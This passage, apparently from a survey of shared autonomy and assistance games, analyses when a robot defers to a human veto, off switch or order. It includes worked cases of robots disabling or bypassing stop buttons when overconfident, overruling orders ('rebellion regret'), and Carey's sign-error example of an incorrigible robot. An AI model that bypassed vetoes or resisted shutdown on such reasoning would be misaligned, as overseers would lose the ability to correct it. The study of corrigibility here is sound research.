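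Real people fall somewhere in between, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent them with the near-rational model, in which errors are rarer when more is at stake. If the robot's belief is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive becomes

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′ is how quickly π rises as U rises, so E[π′] measures how well the person's decisions track what is good for them. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's own best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if these corrections were random. The robot does better by waiting when it is unsure enough, and the person reliable enough, that the first term is larger.

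Their example of the opposite case is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler would not understand a fault well enough to respond to it, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. If the robot is certain of U, it defers only to a person who never errs.

A designer who exaggerates a robot's uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this in a simulation of a robot built for customers with varying preferences, each of whom gives it a noisy signal of what they want. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty, and exaggeration reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

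### A stop button at the fork

Suppose the robot in the two-cup example has reached the fork. It can announce a turn, and the user can stop it before the hand moves. Under hindsight optimization, waiting there costs 3, a correct turn 2 and a wrong turn 6, so compared with waiting, a correct turn is worth 1 and a wrong turn −3. If the belief in L is p, turning left without supervision is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3

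which gives the same threshold of 0.75 as before. With a faultless veto, the wrong turn never happens, and announcing the turn is worth p. The robot can then start at even odds instead of waiting.

If the user errs one time in ten, they stop a tenth of the correct turns and let through a tenth of the wrong ones. Announcing the turn is then worth

0.9 p × 1 + 0.1 (1 − p) × (−3) = 1.2p − 0.3

At even odds, this is still better than waiting. But it is better than turning without supervision only while p is below 0.964. The table shows how the three values change as the user pushes left.

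| Left pushes | Belief in L | Turn without supervision | Faultless veto | Veto that errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

After three pushes, a robot that only minimizes expected cost expects to do better without the stop button, because its user is now more likely to stop a correct turn by mistake than to catch a wrong one. But if a drifting joystick produced the three pushes, the robot's 0.98 confidence is too high, and it ignores the veto when the user needs it.

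When the assistant is confident that a turn is correct, needless stops are the user errors that matter. Under the near-rational model, a user who wrongly stops a correct turn one time in ten would let a wrong turn through only about once in 730 times. Yet the belief above which the veto no longer helps rises only from 0.964 to 0.968.

Higher stakes keep the veto useful at higher levels of confidence. With the hot soup's penalty of 100, a wrong turn is worth 101 less than waiting, so the robot gains from the imperfect veto until its belief passes 0.9989. The robot also needs more confidence before it announces a turn. Its belief must exceed 0.918, which takes two left pushes, compared with four if nobody can stop it.

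These figures leave out the time the announcement takes and the effort of watching the arm and reacting to it. If the announcement took a full step, the turn would be worth only p − 1 even with a faultless veto, which is never better than waiting.

### Premises that can fail

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why a robot uncertain about people's preferences might still not defer to them. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn their actual preferences.

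The off-switch result is a version of the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, which holds for an agent that maximizes expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Some other theories of rational choice, such as those that give extra weight to bad outcomes, allow an agent to turn down free information. A robot built on one of them might be uncertain about what people want and still prefer to act without waiting for the person's decision.

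The fork example shows the second reason. A veto there is informative only to the extent that the user's decision to stop the robot depends on which cup they want. The robot's estimate of the user's reliability matters as much as their actual reliability. If the robot believes that the user errs four times in ten, announcing the turn is worth 1.8p − 1.2, and the robot prefers to act alone once its belief p passes 0.82. After two left pushes it would act alone, bypassing the veto of a user who actually errs only one time in ten.

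The result does not require the original model's bell curve or its particular model of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief the robot may have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates a preference, from which the robot estimates their utilities. The robot never disables its switch if the person is fully rational. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot must be uncertain about their utilities to leave the switch alone, though uncertainty may not be enough.

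Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might disable its switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself. An assistive arm always has another source, the user's steering. By the third push in the two-cup example, the robot has learned so much from the joystick that it no longer gains from the veto.

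The original game also has only one round. Over several rounds, the robot's uncertainty shrinks as it learns, and so does its incentive to defer. This is fine if the robot has learned correctly what the person wants, since it then has little need of correction. But if it becomes certain for bad reasons, nothing in the model stops it from disabling the switch.

### Orders from a fallible person

The off-switch game is about stopping a robot. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at every step and can follow it or do something else. The person knows the reward but sometimes gives a bad order, and the robot tries to infer the reward from the orders. In the simplified version they analyze, the choice at each step has no effect on later ones.

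They define obedience as the probability that the robot follows the current order, and the autonomy advantage as

E[ reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action ]

To earn more reward than a robot that always obeys, a robot must sometimes disobey. The best robot picks the action with the highest expected reward given all the orders so far. "Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that on average this robot never does worse than a blindly obedient one, and that it always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational. As it learns the reward, it comes to follow orders only when they are optimal.

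In the two-cup example, if the user makes three pushes, each correct 80% of the time, a robot that obeys only the last push turns the wrong way 20% of the time. A robot that follows the majority, as in the signaling example, turns the wrong way 10.4% of the time. The two robots act differently only when the first two pushes agree and the third contradicts them, which happens in 16% of cases. The majority is right in four out of five of those cases, so the robot that follows it has a lower average cost from the fork, 2.42 compared with 2.8 for the obedient robot.

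Milli and colleagues also ran simulations with ten actions and ten features that determine the reward. The robot's advantage over an obedient one grew to a maximum while its obedience fell. With a more erratic person, the maximum advantage was larger but took longer to reach, because the robot learned less from each order.

How the robot estimates the reward affects how obedient it is early on. One method ignores any prior and chooses the reward that makes the orders so far most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that if any robot in their class obeys the first order, so does one that uses this method. A robot that uses a prior may disobey the first order. Suppose the prior for L is 0.9 and the user's first push is to the right. The prior odds of 9 to 1 fall to 2.25 to 1, so the robot still gives L a probability of 0.69. A robot that ignores the prior would go right. If the prior is accurate,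 going right after such a push would be wrong more than two thirds of the time.

A robot of this kind will never follow certain orders. Suppose a robot can set a heater to low, medium or high, and assumes that comfort either rises or falls steadily with temperature. No preference it considers possible makes medium the best setting, so it overrules everyone who asks for medium. Milli and colleagues warn that with a wrong model the autonomy advantage can become "the rebellion regret". They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience until then.

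Their result, which concerns commands, is compatible with the off-switch game, which concerns vetoes. At the fork, a push to the right from a user who is correct 80% of the time should change the robot's choice only if its belief in L was below 0.8. If the same user's stops are also correct 80% of the time, announcing the turn and allowing a veto is better than turning without supervision until that belief passes 0.92. The veto deserves more weight because a needless stop has a cost of 1, while obeying a wrong command sends the hand the wrong way. When mistakes are harder to reverse than delays, a designer can have a robot weigh commands against its own belief and still obey a stop button.

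### When no action can correct the robot in time

A person without a stop button has to correct the robot through their own actions, and this may be impossible even if they make no mistakes. Lazarski and Fisac show this with an example in which a person and a robot take turns building a four-block shape, and only the person knows which of two shapes they want.

After one turn each, the structure is two blocks high. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. A correct block earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1.

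Suppose the person wants the low shape and places a block at the side. For a literal robot, someone who wants the low shape has only one correct move, while someone who wants the tall shape has two and might choose either. The block at the side is therefore only twice as likely from a person who wants the low shape. If b is the robot's prior for the low shape, its belief after the move is at most

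2b / (1 + b)

however rational it takes the person to be. The general formula for two goals is

m b / (m b + k b′)

Here k is the number of moves that are best for the true goal, m is the number that are best for the rival goal, and b and b′ are the prior probabilities of the two goals. The formula applies when every best move for the true goal is also a best move for the rival. Lazarski and Fisac call this limit the inference ceiling.

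When b is below one third, the ceiling is below one half. A robot that starts with a probability above two thirds for the tall shape will still favor it after the most informative move available, and will complete the wrong shape by putting the last block on top. If the person instead puts the third block on top, the robot concludes that they want the tall shape and puts the last block at the side, which also completes the wrong shape.

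A pragmatic robot reaches a different conclusion, because it assumes that the person imagines a literal robot that occasionally makes a mistake. If they want the tall shape, putting a block on top is slightly safer, because the robot is then less likely to misplace the last one. If they want the low shape, a block at the side is clearly better. Each shape therefore has its own best move, so a perfectly rational person can show the robot which shape they want with a single block, whatever the robot's prior. The person loses nothing by signaling this way, because both moves were equally good for someone who wanted the tall shape. When every goal has a signal like this, one round of such reasoning is optimal, and Lazarski and Fisac give a procedure that finds the signals as quickly as planning with a known goal.

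How much control this restores depends on how careful the person is. With a prior of 0.2 for the low shape, the literal robot's belief in that shape after a block at the side can't exceed one third. Under Lazarski and Fisac's formulas, with the imagined robot's rationality set to 1, the pragmatic robot's belief rises to 0.71 if the person's β is 5. If β is 1, it reaches only 0.31, and the robot still builds the wrong shape. The person must also be more careful when the imagined robot rarely errs, because the difference between the two moves is then very small.

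The study contains proofs and computed examples but no human participants, so it is unknown whether people would choose blocks this way. If they act literally, a pragmatic robot can do worse than a literal one. With the same prior, a literal robot always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. A pragmatic robot with literal users is right only 60% of the time, because half of those who want the tall shape begin at the side.

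The claim that nothing can correct the literal robot also applies only to the two sensible placements. Lazarski and Fisac leave out odd moves, such as putting a block far from the structure, and expect that a robot seeing one would typically lose confidence and not act. The person has no veto over the last block either. If the robot announced its placement and waited, a person who wanted the low shape could stop it, so a stop button would help even when the robot's inference fails.

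### Games over who holds the controls

Blending and hedging let both parties move the arm at the same time. In other systems, only one has control at any moment, as when a driver takes the wheel from an autopilot. Banik and Hovakimyan model such handovers as games in *Flip Co-op* (2025), *Flip-Team* (2026) and *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026).

The person and the program share one total cost, which includes a cost h when the person acts to change who is in control and a cost a when the program does. These can stand for effort, attention or the risk of switching control. Control passes from the person to the program only when both agree. When the program has control, the person can try to override it, which works only with probability p, or both can agree to hand control to the person, which always works.

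Let D be the amount by which future costs are higher if the program keeps control than if the person takes over. Compared with leaving the program in control, the expected extra costs are:

- override: h − pD
- agreed handover: h + a − D

Overriding is better than doing nothing when D is at least h/p, and better than an agreed handover when D is at most a/(1 − p). Both conditions can hold only if

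p ≥ h / (h + a)

For example, when h is 0.3 and a is 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. A person whose overrides succeed less than 60% of the time should leave the program in control or agree on a handover instead of overriding alone.

The published rule can be wrong below this threshold. It calls for an agreed handover whenever D is above a/(1 − p), even if D is below h + a and doing nothing would be better. For example, if h is 0.35, a is 0.2, and p and D are both 0.4, the rule would have the team give up 0.55 for a handover that saves only 0.4.

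Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model in simulations, including one in which a drone had to descend to a target altitude in 30 steps. A controller that corrected errors quickly stood in for the human, and the program was a slower controller that used less effort. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs.

| Who has control | Total cost | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Always the program | 45.6 | 0% |
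| Always the human | 43.2 | 100% |
| The human, whenever the error is large | 55.3 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 56% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than with constant human control and 11% lower than with the program alone. The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, but its own table doesn't support those figures. Switching on error alone did worst, which suggests that a simple takeover alarm can be worse than never switching. In *Flip-Team*'s lane-keeping simulation, the upper bound on the cost was 18.65% lower than with the program always in control, but only about 1% lower than with the human always in control.

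Unlike in the off-switch game, both parties in these games know the objective. The person should therefore take control when their steering would be enough better than the program's to justify the switch, and the program learns nothing new about what they want from an override. *Flip Co-op*, however, considers people and programs whose aims partly differ, and suggests that a low p may be a sign of such a mismatch.

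The meaning of p also varies. In *Flip-Team*, p is the probability that an override attempt works, which can depend on delays or interface design, so designers could simply make overrides reliable. In *Principled Authority Switching*, p is the probability that the person intervenes, which designers are meant to estimate from past behavior. If p is too low, Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting the operator. If it is consistently high, they suggest that the person may be intervening too much and that designers could build trust in the program. But if a system doesn't know the user's goal, frequent overrides could equally mean that the system has the goal wrong, and encouraging the user to trust it would then remove the evidence that could correct it.

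## The value of information: watching, nudging and asking

An override gives a program evidence about the user's goal, but only after the program has started doing something the user doesn't want. To get evidence earlier, the program can watch what the user does unprompted, move the arm so that the user's reaction reveals the goal, or ask. Each of these can take time or effort, or annoy the user. Whether one is worthwhile depends on how the evidence would change what the program does.

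### What one push is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in later decisions from learning something now, before deducting the cost of learning it. For a program with belief b that could observe o,

value of o = [ the minimum over a of the expected cost under b ] − [ the average over o of the minimum over a of the expected cost under b′ ]

where b′ is the belief after the observation. The first term is the cost of the best action chosen now. The second is the average cost if the program chooses after seeing o.

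In the two-cup example, a robot that turns at the fork when the odds are even has an average cost of 4, compared with 2 for a robot that knows which cup is right. Learning the right cup for certain is therefore worth 2. A single push that is correct 80% of the time lowers the average cost to 2.8, so it is worth 1.2.

A second push has no value to a robot that turns immediately afterward. Suppose the first push was to the left, so the belief in L is 0.8. If the second is also to the left, the robot goes left, as it would have anyway. If the second is to the right, the odds are even again, and left is still as good as right. Yet the second push reduces entropy by about 0.18 bits on average, compared with 0.28 for the first.

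### Why hindsight optimization never pays for information

Hindsight optimization estimates the future cost as V_HS, the average of the costs-to-go for each known goal, weighted by the belief. V_HS is therefore linear in the belief. Under Bayes' rule, the beliefs that could follow an observation average to the present belief. From even odds, for instance, one push moves the belief in L to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, which averages to 0.5. The average of V_HS after any observation therefore equals V_HS before it, so the method gives every observation a value of zero. The true cost-to-go is not linear. At the fork, it is highest at even odds and falls as the belief approaches certainty in either goal, so an observation that moves the belief toward either goal lowers the expected cost.

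Javdani and colleagues accept this weakness because steering supplies information anyway and because they expect questions to frustrate people. The two-cup path suggests another reason to accept it. On the approach, a literal user pushes forward no matter which cup they want, so the push reveals nothing, but the robot doesn't yet need to know the goal. At the fork, the cups require different pushes, so the next push is informative just when the robot needs it. This works only if the user keeps pushing.

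### Turn, wait or ask

Suppose the robot is at the fork and considers both cups equally likely. Suppose also that the user has no stop button to veto a turn. Asking a question takes one step, and answering it takes 0.2 of effort. The robot then knows which cup the user wants and needs two more steps, so the steps and effort add up to 3.2.

If the robot waits instead, let r be the probability in each step that the user makes a push that settles the goal. The average wait is 1/r steps, so the total is 1/r + 2. Asking is better when

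1/r + 2 > 3.2, which means r < 5/6

| Chance per step of a push that settles the goal | Turn at random | Wait | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 7 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 4 | no limit | 3.2 |

Hindsight optimization gives waiting a value of 3 in every row, so the robot never asks. If the user has let go of the joystick, the robot stays at the fork indefinitely, although even a random turn would be better.

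A program that doesn't know r can learn about it when the user doesn't push. Suppose the program is 90% sure that the user will push in the next step, and otherwise expects no push at all. If it waits one step and asks only if the user hasn't pushed, its average cost is 3.12, slightly less than if it asks immediately.

The value of asking also depends on how reliable the answer is. If the user gives the wrong answer one time in five, for example because they misread the screen, asking costs 4, the same as guessing. With the hot soup, an equally unreliable answer still lowers the average cost from 53 to 23.6.

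A question delays the task less when the robot has to pause anyway, as the feeding arm of Nanavati and colleagues does above the plate. If the question takes no extra step, its only penalty is the 0.2 for effort, and asking is better than waiting even for a user who always pushes immediately.

### Getting more out of ordinary inputs

A program can also reduce the input it needs by showing the user what it currently believes. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024), 25 people online and 10 in person guided a robot to a goal, with and without a display of its belief. People gave less input when they could see the belief. Without the display, the online participants had to guess the robot's intended goal from its motion. Each online interaction ended only when the robot reached the correct goal, so the online participants succeeded with less input. The paper interprets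 the reduction as greater willingness to yield control to a robot that communicates. Users may also stop correcting the robot simply because they can see that it has the right goal.

When the user is silent, the program has to decide how long earlier inputs should count. In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, Gopinath and Argall (2020) gradually return the belief to equal probabilities for all goals when the user stops steering. They argue that people with motor impairments often pause because of fatigue or to change modes, and that old evidence becomes outdated. In 500 simulated trials in which the goal could change, their method identified the current goal 87.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for a Bayesian update that allowed for changing goals and 59.2% for a method based on the distance covered so far. Its advantage over the Bayesian update is therefore in how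 it handles silence, when the Bayesian belief can settle on unequal probabilities that no recent input supports.

### Cars that test other drivers

At the fork, the robot could also edge toward one cup and see whether the user objects. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, suggested using such probes in shared autonomy, but they tested the idea on simulated cars. Their program had to find out whether another driver was attentive or distracted. It chose maneuvers to maximize

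[ H(b) − H(b′) ] + λ × (reward for driving well)

where H is the entropy of the belief and λ is a weight that they set by experiment. The first term rewards the car for becoming more certain about the driver.

The program predicted how drivers would react to each maneuver using a reward function learned from people's driving in a simulator. To represent a distracted driver, it used the same function with less weight on avoiding collisions. It favored maneuvers to which attentive and distracted drivers would react differently. As a result, the car nudged into the next lane, braked in front of the driver or inched into an intersection.

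Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in all three situations with a steering wheel and pedals, either watching the road or playing a game on a phone. In the passive condition, the car only avoided collisions and updated its belief from what it happened to see. With probing, it estimated a significantly higher probability of attentiveness for attentive drivers and a significantly lower one for distracted drivers. Averaged over both conditions, the probability was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones.

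The study measured how accurate the car's belief about the driver was, but not whether the car drove better afterward or whether the drivers were comfortable. Sadigh and colleagues warn that people might not always react well to being probed. A defensive driver might even become aggressive, which would change what the car was trying to measure. Probing is also a safety risk, since the distracted drivers it is meant to identify are the least likely to react in time. The term for driving well in the car's objective limited this risk by making the car brake less, return to its own lane, or back out of the intersection when a driver was distracted.

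In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car went further and used what it learned from probing to improve the driver's experience and the overall outcome, compared with a passive learner. The simulated drivers did not adapt to the car, so the study could not show the change in behavior that concerned Sadigh and colleagues.

For the arm at the fork, the cost of a probe is easy to calculate. Suppose the robot moves a fraction f of a step to the left and the user reacts at once and correctly. If the user wants L, the total cost is still 2. If they want R, the robot pays for the wrong movement and has to come back, so the total is 2 + 4f. At even odds the average is

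2 + 2f

A quarter-step nudge gives an average of 2.5, which is better than asking. With the hot soup, the average becomes 2 + 51f, so the same nudge gives 14.75 and asking is far better. A smaller nudge is safer, but the user is less likely to notice it. If the program takes their silence for agreement, the probe makes its belief less accurate.

### Steering the user into revealing inputs

A robot arm can also get information without moving toward any goal. If two cups stand at the same height, one to the left and one to the right, a user who moves the hand sideways reveals a lot about which cup they want, but moving it up or down reveals nothing. Some control modes are therefore more informative than others, and Gopinath and Argall had the program choose the mode.

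For each direction the hand can move, their program simulates the user pushing that way and predicts how the belief would change. It scores the predicted belief by the highest probability, the gaps between the goals' probabilities, the gap between the top two, and how fast the probabilities would keep diverging. When the user presses a request button, the program switches to the mode with the highest total score.

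Eight people controlled a Kinova arm with either a joystick, which had five modes, or switches in a headrest, which had seven. They reached for one of five objects, or poured out a cup and put it down in one of two places. In some trials, they made every mode change themselves. In the others, they could also ask the program to choose a mode, and had to do so at least once. A blending program helped in both conditions.

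| Measure | Effect of letting the program choose a mode |
|---|---|
| Button presses, headrest switches | Significantly fewer |
| Button presses, joystick | Fewer mode switches, but the requests used up the gain |
| Completion time | No significant difference |
| Successful trials | 148 of 160, against 94 of 96 by hand |
| Delay after each request | About 2 to 2.5 seconds |

The program's average share of control was 0.27 with the requested modes, compared with 0.25, but the difference was not significant. Participants overwhelmingly preferred having the option, yet only four of the eight called it user-friendly. They often requested a mode and then switched out of it without steering, so the request took effort but gave the program no information. Gopinath and Argall suggest that participants may not have understood how their steering could help the program, and attribute some of the frustration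 to the delay.

The user kept control throughout, since the program changed a mode only on request. Gopinath, Thompson and Argall (2022), in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, gave the program more freedom. The user and the program take turns. When the program is uncertain, it uses its turn to move the hand and change the mode, putting the arm where the user's next input should say most about the goal. It scores each possible state s, which combines a hand position and a mode, by

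D(s) = [ expected information about the goal from the next input ] − λ × [ expected distance from the goal ]

The distance term favors positions near the likely goals. When the program is confident, it instead moves toward the inferred goal on its turn. The information term also allows for unreliable interfaces, where the input the robot receives may differ from the one the user intended.

In a study with nine people, this reduced mode switches, completion times and the number of turns the user needed, and the program contributed more of the movement. Taking turns lets the user rest and see clearly what the program is doing, but the user has to accept that the arm sometimes moves to a place they did not choose.

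In *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) describe a program that balances moving to places where the user's input is informative against moving toward the goal it has inferred. They tested it on people who were doing another task at the same time, and who therefore steered less attentively, which makes watching them less useful. They compared it with plain teleoperation and with assistance that only moved toward the inferred goal. With either kind of assistance, users finished tasks significantly faster than with teleoperation, and the belief settled on the user's goal sooner. Brooks and Szafir report trade-offs between the two kinds of assistance, so the experiment supports assistance in general more strongly than it supports moving to gather information.

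### Learning a reward first, or learning while helping

The probing car receives a reward for any reduction in uncertainty, even one that wouldn't change what it does. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues argued that an assistant doesn't need such a reward if it learns and acts in one process, because it will then ask only questions whose answers could affect its actions, and only when those answers become relevant.

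In reward learning, the program first learns the person's reward function from their behavior or answers, and then acts to maximize it. This is an assistance problem with the restriction that the program can't do the task in the first phase or learn in the second. Lifting the restriction can't lower the best achievable value, so the best assistant does at least as well as the best two-phase learner.

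In one example, a robot has to bake a pie while the person, who has a favorite filling, is busy. A robot that must learn the reward before acting has to wait or guess. A robot that learns while it acts can make the dough, which every filling needs, and find out about the filling later. Hindsight optimization would also start with the dough, but it would never plan to ask which filling the person wants.

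In the two-cup example, suppose the wanted cup is full one time in ten, and only when it is full does the robot need to know whether the user would accept a slower trip to avoid a spill. Always asking beforehand has a cost of 1.2 per trip, while asking only after finding the cup full has an average cost of 0.12. Similarly, if the user signals which cup they want during the approach in 60% of trips, a robot that waits until the fork has to ask in only 40% of them, at an average cost of 0.48.

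Asking earlier can be better, however, if the robot can ask about the cup while it moves toward the fork. It then loses no step, and the only penalty is 0.2 for the question on every trip. This is lower than the expected penalty of waiting until the fork, unless the user signals in more than five sixths of trips. An assistant that plans its learning and movement together can compare these options, while one that learns first always asks at the start.

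*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) gives a small example of information gathering without a direct reward for it. A simulated principal and assistant collected objects on a grid. Both gained 1 for each object of the type the principal wanted and lost 1 for any other, but only the principal knew the type. In one experiment, each could see just one square and the objects lay around the edge, so the assistant had to travel with the principal to find out what it collected. The pair earned 4.7 on average, including 1.9 from the assistant's own objects, so the assistant had learned enough about the principal's goal to contribute.

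The same comparison applies to language-model assistants, which developers commonly train with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF fits a reward to people's judgments and then trains the model to maximize it. *AssistanceZero* argues that assistance games avoid drawbacks of RLHF because they model the interaction and the assistant's uncertainty about the user's goal. It adds that an assistant's actions should complement the user's instead of predicting or replacing them.

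Shah and colleagues' argument is about the best possible assistant, which is harder to compute than a two-phase learner. A program that plans questions has to consider every possible answer and what it would do after each one. Hindsight optimization avoids this lookahead. The gain from lookahead can also be small, as it was when Fern and colleagues added it to their assistants, though those assistants could not ask questions.

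### Choosing the question and the moment

A practical program can use the value of a question without solving the whole problem. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) have a robot show a person two possible actions and ask which is better. The program chooses what to ask and when to ask it by the expected value of asking, so it can stay silent when no answer would help much. They chose comparisons because these are easy to answer, and because frequent or complicated requests for feedback burden the person.

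Later work applies active information gathering to groups (*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, 2025). *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) considers automated vehicles that can clarify a request, explain a maneuver or prepare the driver to take control, and then adapt to the response. Because such a vehicle influences the behavior it observes, established findings on attention, trust and takeovers may not carry over. Those findings depend on how researchers obtained the observations and on how the assistance changes the driving task. Feng's research priorities include determining how these interventions affect drivers and designing the interaction together with the driving.

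The same problem could arise at the fork. Suppose a user pushes with probability 0.9 at each step when the robot never asks, so that waiting is slightly better than asking. If the robot asks anyway on a few trips, the user may learn to wait for the question. Once the probability of a push falls below 5/6, the program calculates that asking is better, and the user has even less reason to push. The robot then has to interrupt on every trip to get the information it used to get from the joystick.

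## What the assistant assumes about the person

Hedging, deference and asking all depend on a model of the person, which includes the goals they may have and the probability of each input under each goal. Both are usually treated as fixed, so if a user learns to wait for the robot's question, the model's estimate of how often they push becomes wrong. A mismatch between the model and the real person is called misspecification. It can cause a robot to hedge across the wrong goals, ignore a veto it should obey, or ask a question that has no right answer.

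### When the real goal isn't on the list

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away because she wants it farther from her body. The robot's objective has no term for distance from people, only for distance from the table. Her push also lowers the arm slightly, so the robot infers that she wants it closer to the table and moves it there.

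A belief over goals can hide this kind of error, because Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 even when every goal explains the evidence badly. Suppose that the user in the two-cup example wants a bowl straight ahead of the fork, but the program knows only about the cups. On a long approach the user pushes left five times and right five times to keep the hand centered. The belief in L is then 0.5, as if the user had done nothing. If the program also considers a "neither" hypothesis, under which left and right pushes are equally likely, the ten pushes are

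(0.25 / 0.16)⁵ ≈ 9.3

times as likely under that hypothesis as under either cup. A starting probability of 0.1 for "neither" rises to 0.51.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, get a similar effect without an extra goal. They treat β, the carefulness parameter in the near-rational user model, as unknown, and keep a joint belief over β and the person's objective θ:

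new b(θ, β) is proportional to P(u | x, θ, β) b(θ, β)

If no objective explains the person's inputs well, a low β becomes likely under every objective. The robot then treats the inputs as close to random and learns little from them.

This calculation is too slow for an arm that has to respond to a push immediately, so the 2018 method uses a shortcut. It compares the person's push u with u*, the weakest push that would have changed the features the robot knows about by the same amount:

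estimated β = k / ( 2 (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) )

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push. Suppose k is 2 and only the downward part affects the distance to the table. A push of 1 unit down and 0.1 sideways gives an estimate of 100, so the person probably meant to lower the arm. A push of 1 unit down and 3 sideways gives 0.11, because someone who only wanted to lower the arm could have done it with far less effort. The robot learns from each push in proportion to how relevant it seems, and learns nothing from a push that seems irrelevant.

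To test the estimate, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a JACO arm once as it carried a cup. Participants changed its distance from the table, its distance from themselves, or the angle of the cup. The researchers replayed the recordings for simulated robots whose models included only some of these features. The estimated β was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person had meant to correct (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature also noticeably changed the features in the model, so a robot that treated every push as relevant would have learned something false. In a later study with live users, the method reduced this unintended learning.

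It can't catch every missing goal. If the bowl is just behind cup L, the user pushes left every time, and after three pushes the belief in L is 0.98, with no sign that a goal is missing. Bobu and colleagues expect this confusion to become more common as robots consider more possible objectives, since some objective will fit almost any single input. Only more, and more varied, input can then show that no objective fits all of it.

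Leaving the person's actual goal out of the robot's set of possible goals affects all three behaviors. A hedging robot still helps if the bowl is beyond the fork, but if the bowl is beside the starting point, every step forward makes the trip longer. A robot that is wrongly confident that the goal is L has less reason to accept a veto. The robot can also calculate that asking "left or right?" is worthwhile, even though neither answer is true. Adding a "something else" option would be more useful than asking a more precise question about the cups.

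### A sign error and a stop command

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) applies the same concern to shutdown, showing that a programming error can remove the reason a robot has in the off-switch game to accept being switched off.

In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and recommends an action. The robot has the correct formula in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% a sign error gives it 2 + 52θ, and it does not know that this error can happen.

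To the faulty robot the risky action looks worth 2 or 54, so it always prefers it to the safe one, whatever the person recommends. In 5% of all cases θ is 1 and the robot is faulty, and the loss of 50 contributes −2.5 to the average. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average is at most

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 2.5 = −1.05

Adding a stop command does not help, because stopping is worth 0 to the person and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing. Carey then tries several remedies.

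| Design | Can the person get a positive average? |
|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the stop command | No |
| Hard-coded to obey it | Yes, 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but able to avoid the state in which the command works | No |
| Also given a large reward for shutting down | No, since it shuts down even when it works correctly |
| Given as much for shutting down as it expects from continuing, and avoiding the command has a small cost | Yes |
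| The same, but avoiding the command brings a small gain | No |

The last two rows differ only in whether the robot can gain by avoiding the command, for example by finding another use for the button's hardware. Carey therefore calls this remedy brittle.

The earlier theorems on off switches and obedience don't cover his example because they assume that the robot has the correct belief about θ. Carey argues that a wrong prior can cause the same failure. Suppose the robot's prior for cup L is 0.999, but the user wants a different cup, and the user's veto is wrong one time in ten. As in the earlier calculation, the robot chooses to act without the veto while its belief in L is above 0.964, so the user has to push right three times before the robot would choose to keep the veto. If the prior is exactly 1, no number of pushes is enough.

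A robot could check its model of the person before relying on it. Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the robot obeys for a fixed number of steps, then acts on its own only if its model has predicted the person's orders well. He objects that a robot could pass this check while mistaking two different actions for one. It would perfectly predict that the person orders one of the two, but then always carry out the worse one. If the better one is shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore shutdown orders.

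Carey prefers a small, separately verified module that can shut the robot down even if the rest of the program is wrong, along with a robot that has no incentive to remove the module. *Human Control* (2023) shows how much an assistance game needs to give a similar assurance without such a module. Its sufficient conditions include that the robot knows the person's preferences from what it has observed, that it knows what the person has seen, and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi separates deference from the task by giving the agent one utility term for deference and another for preserving access to the switch, weighted so that the task reward can't outweigh them. A sign error in the task reward then shouldn't remove the reason to obey, although the deference term itself still has to be right.

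### When people don't act as the model predicts

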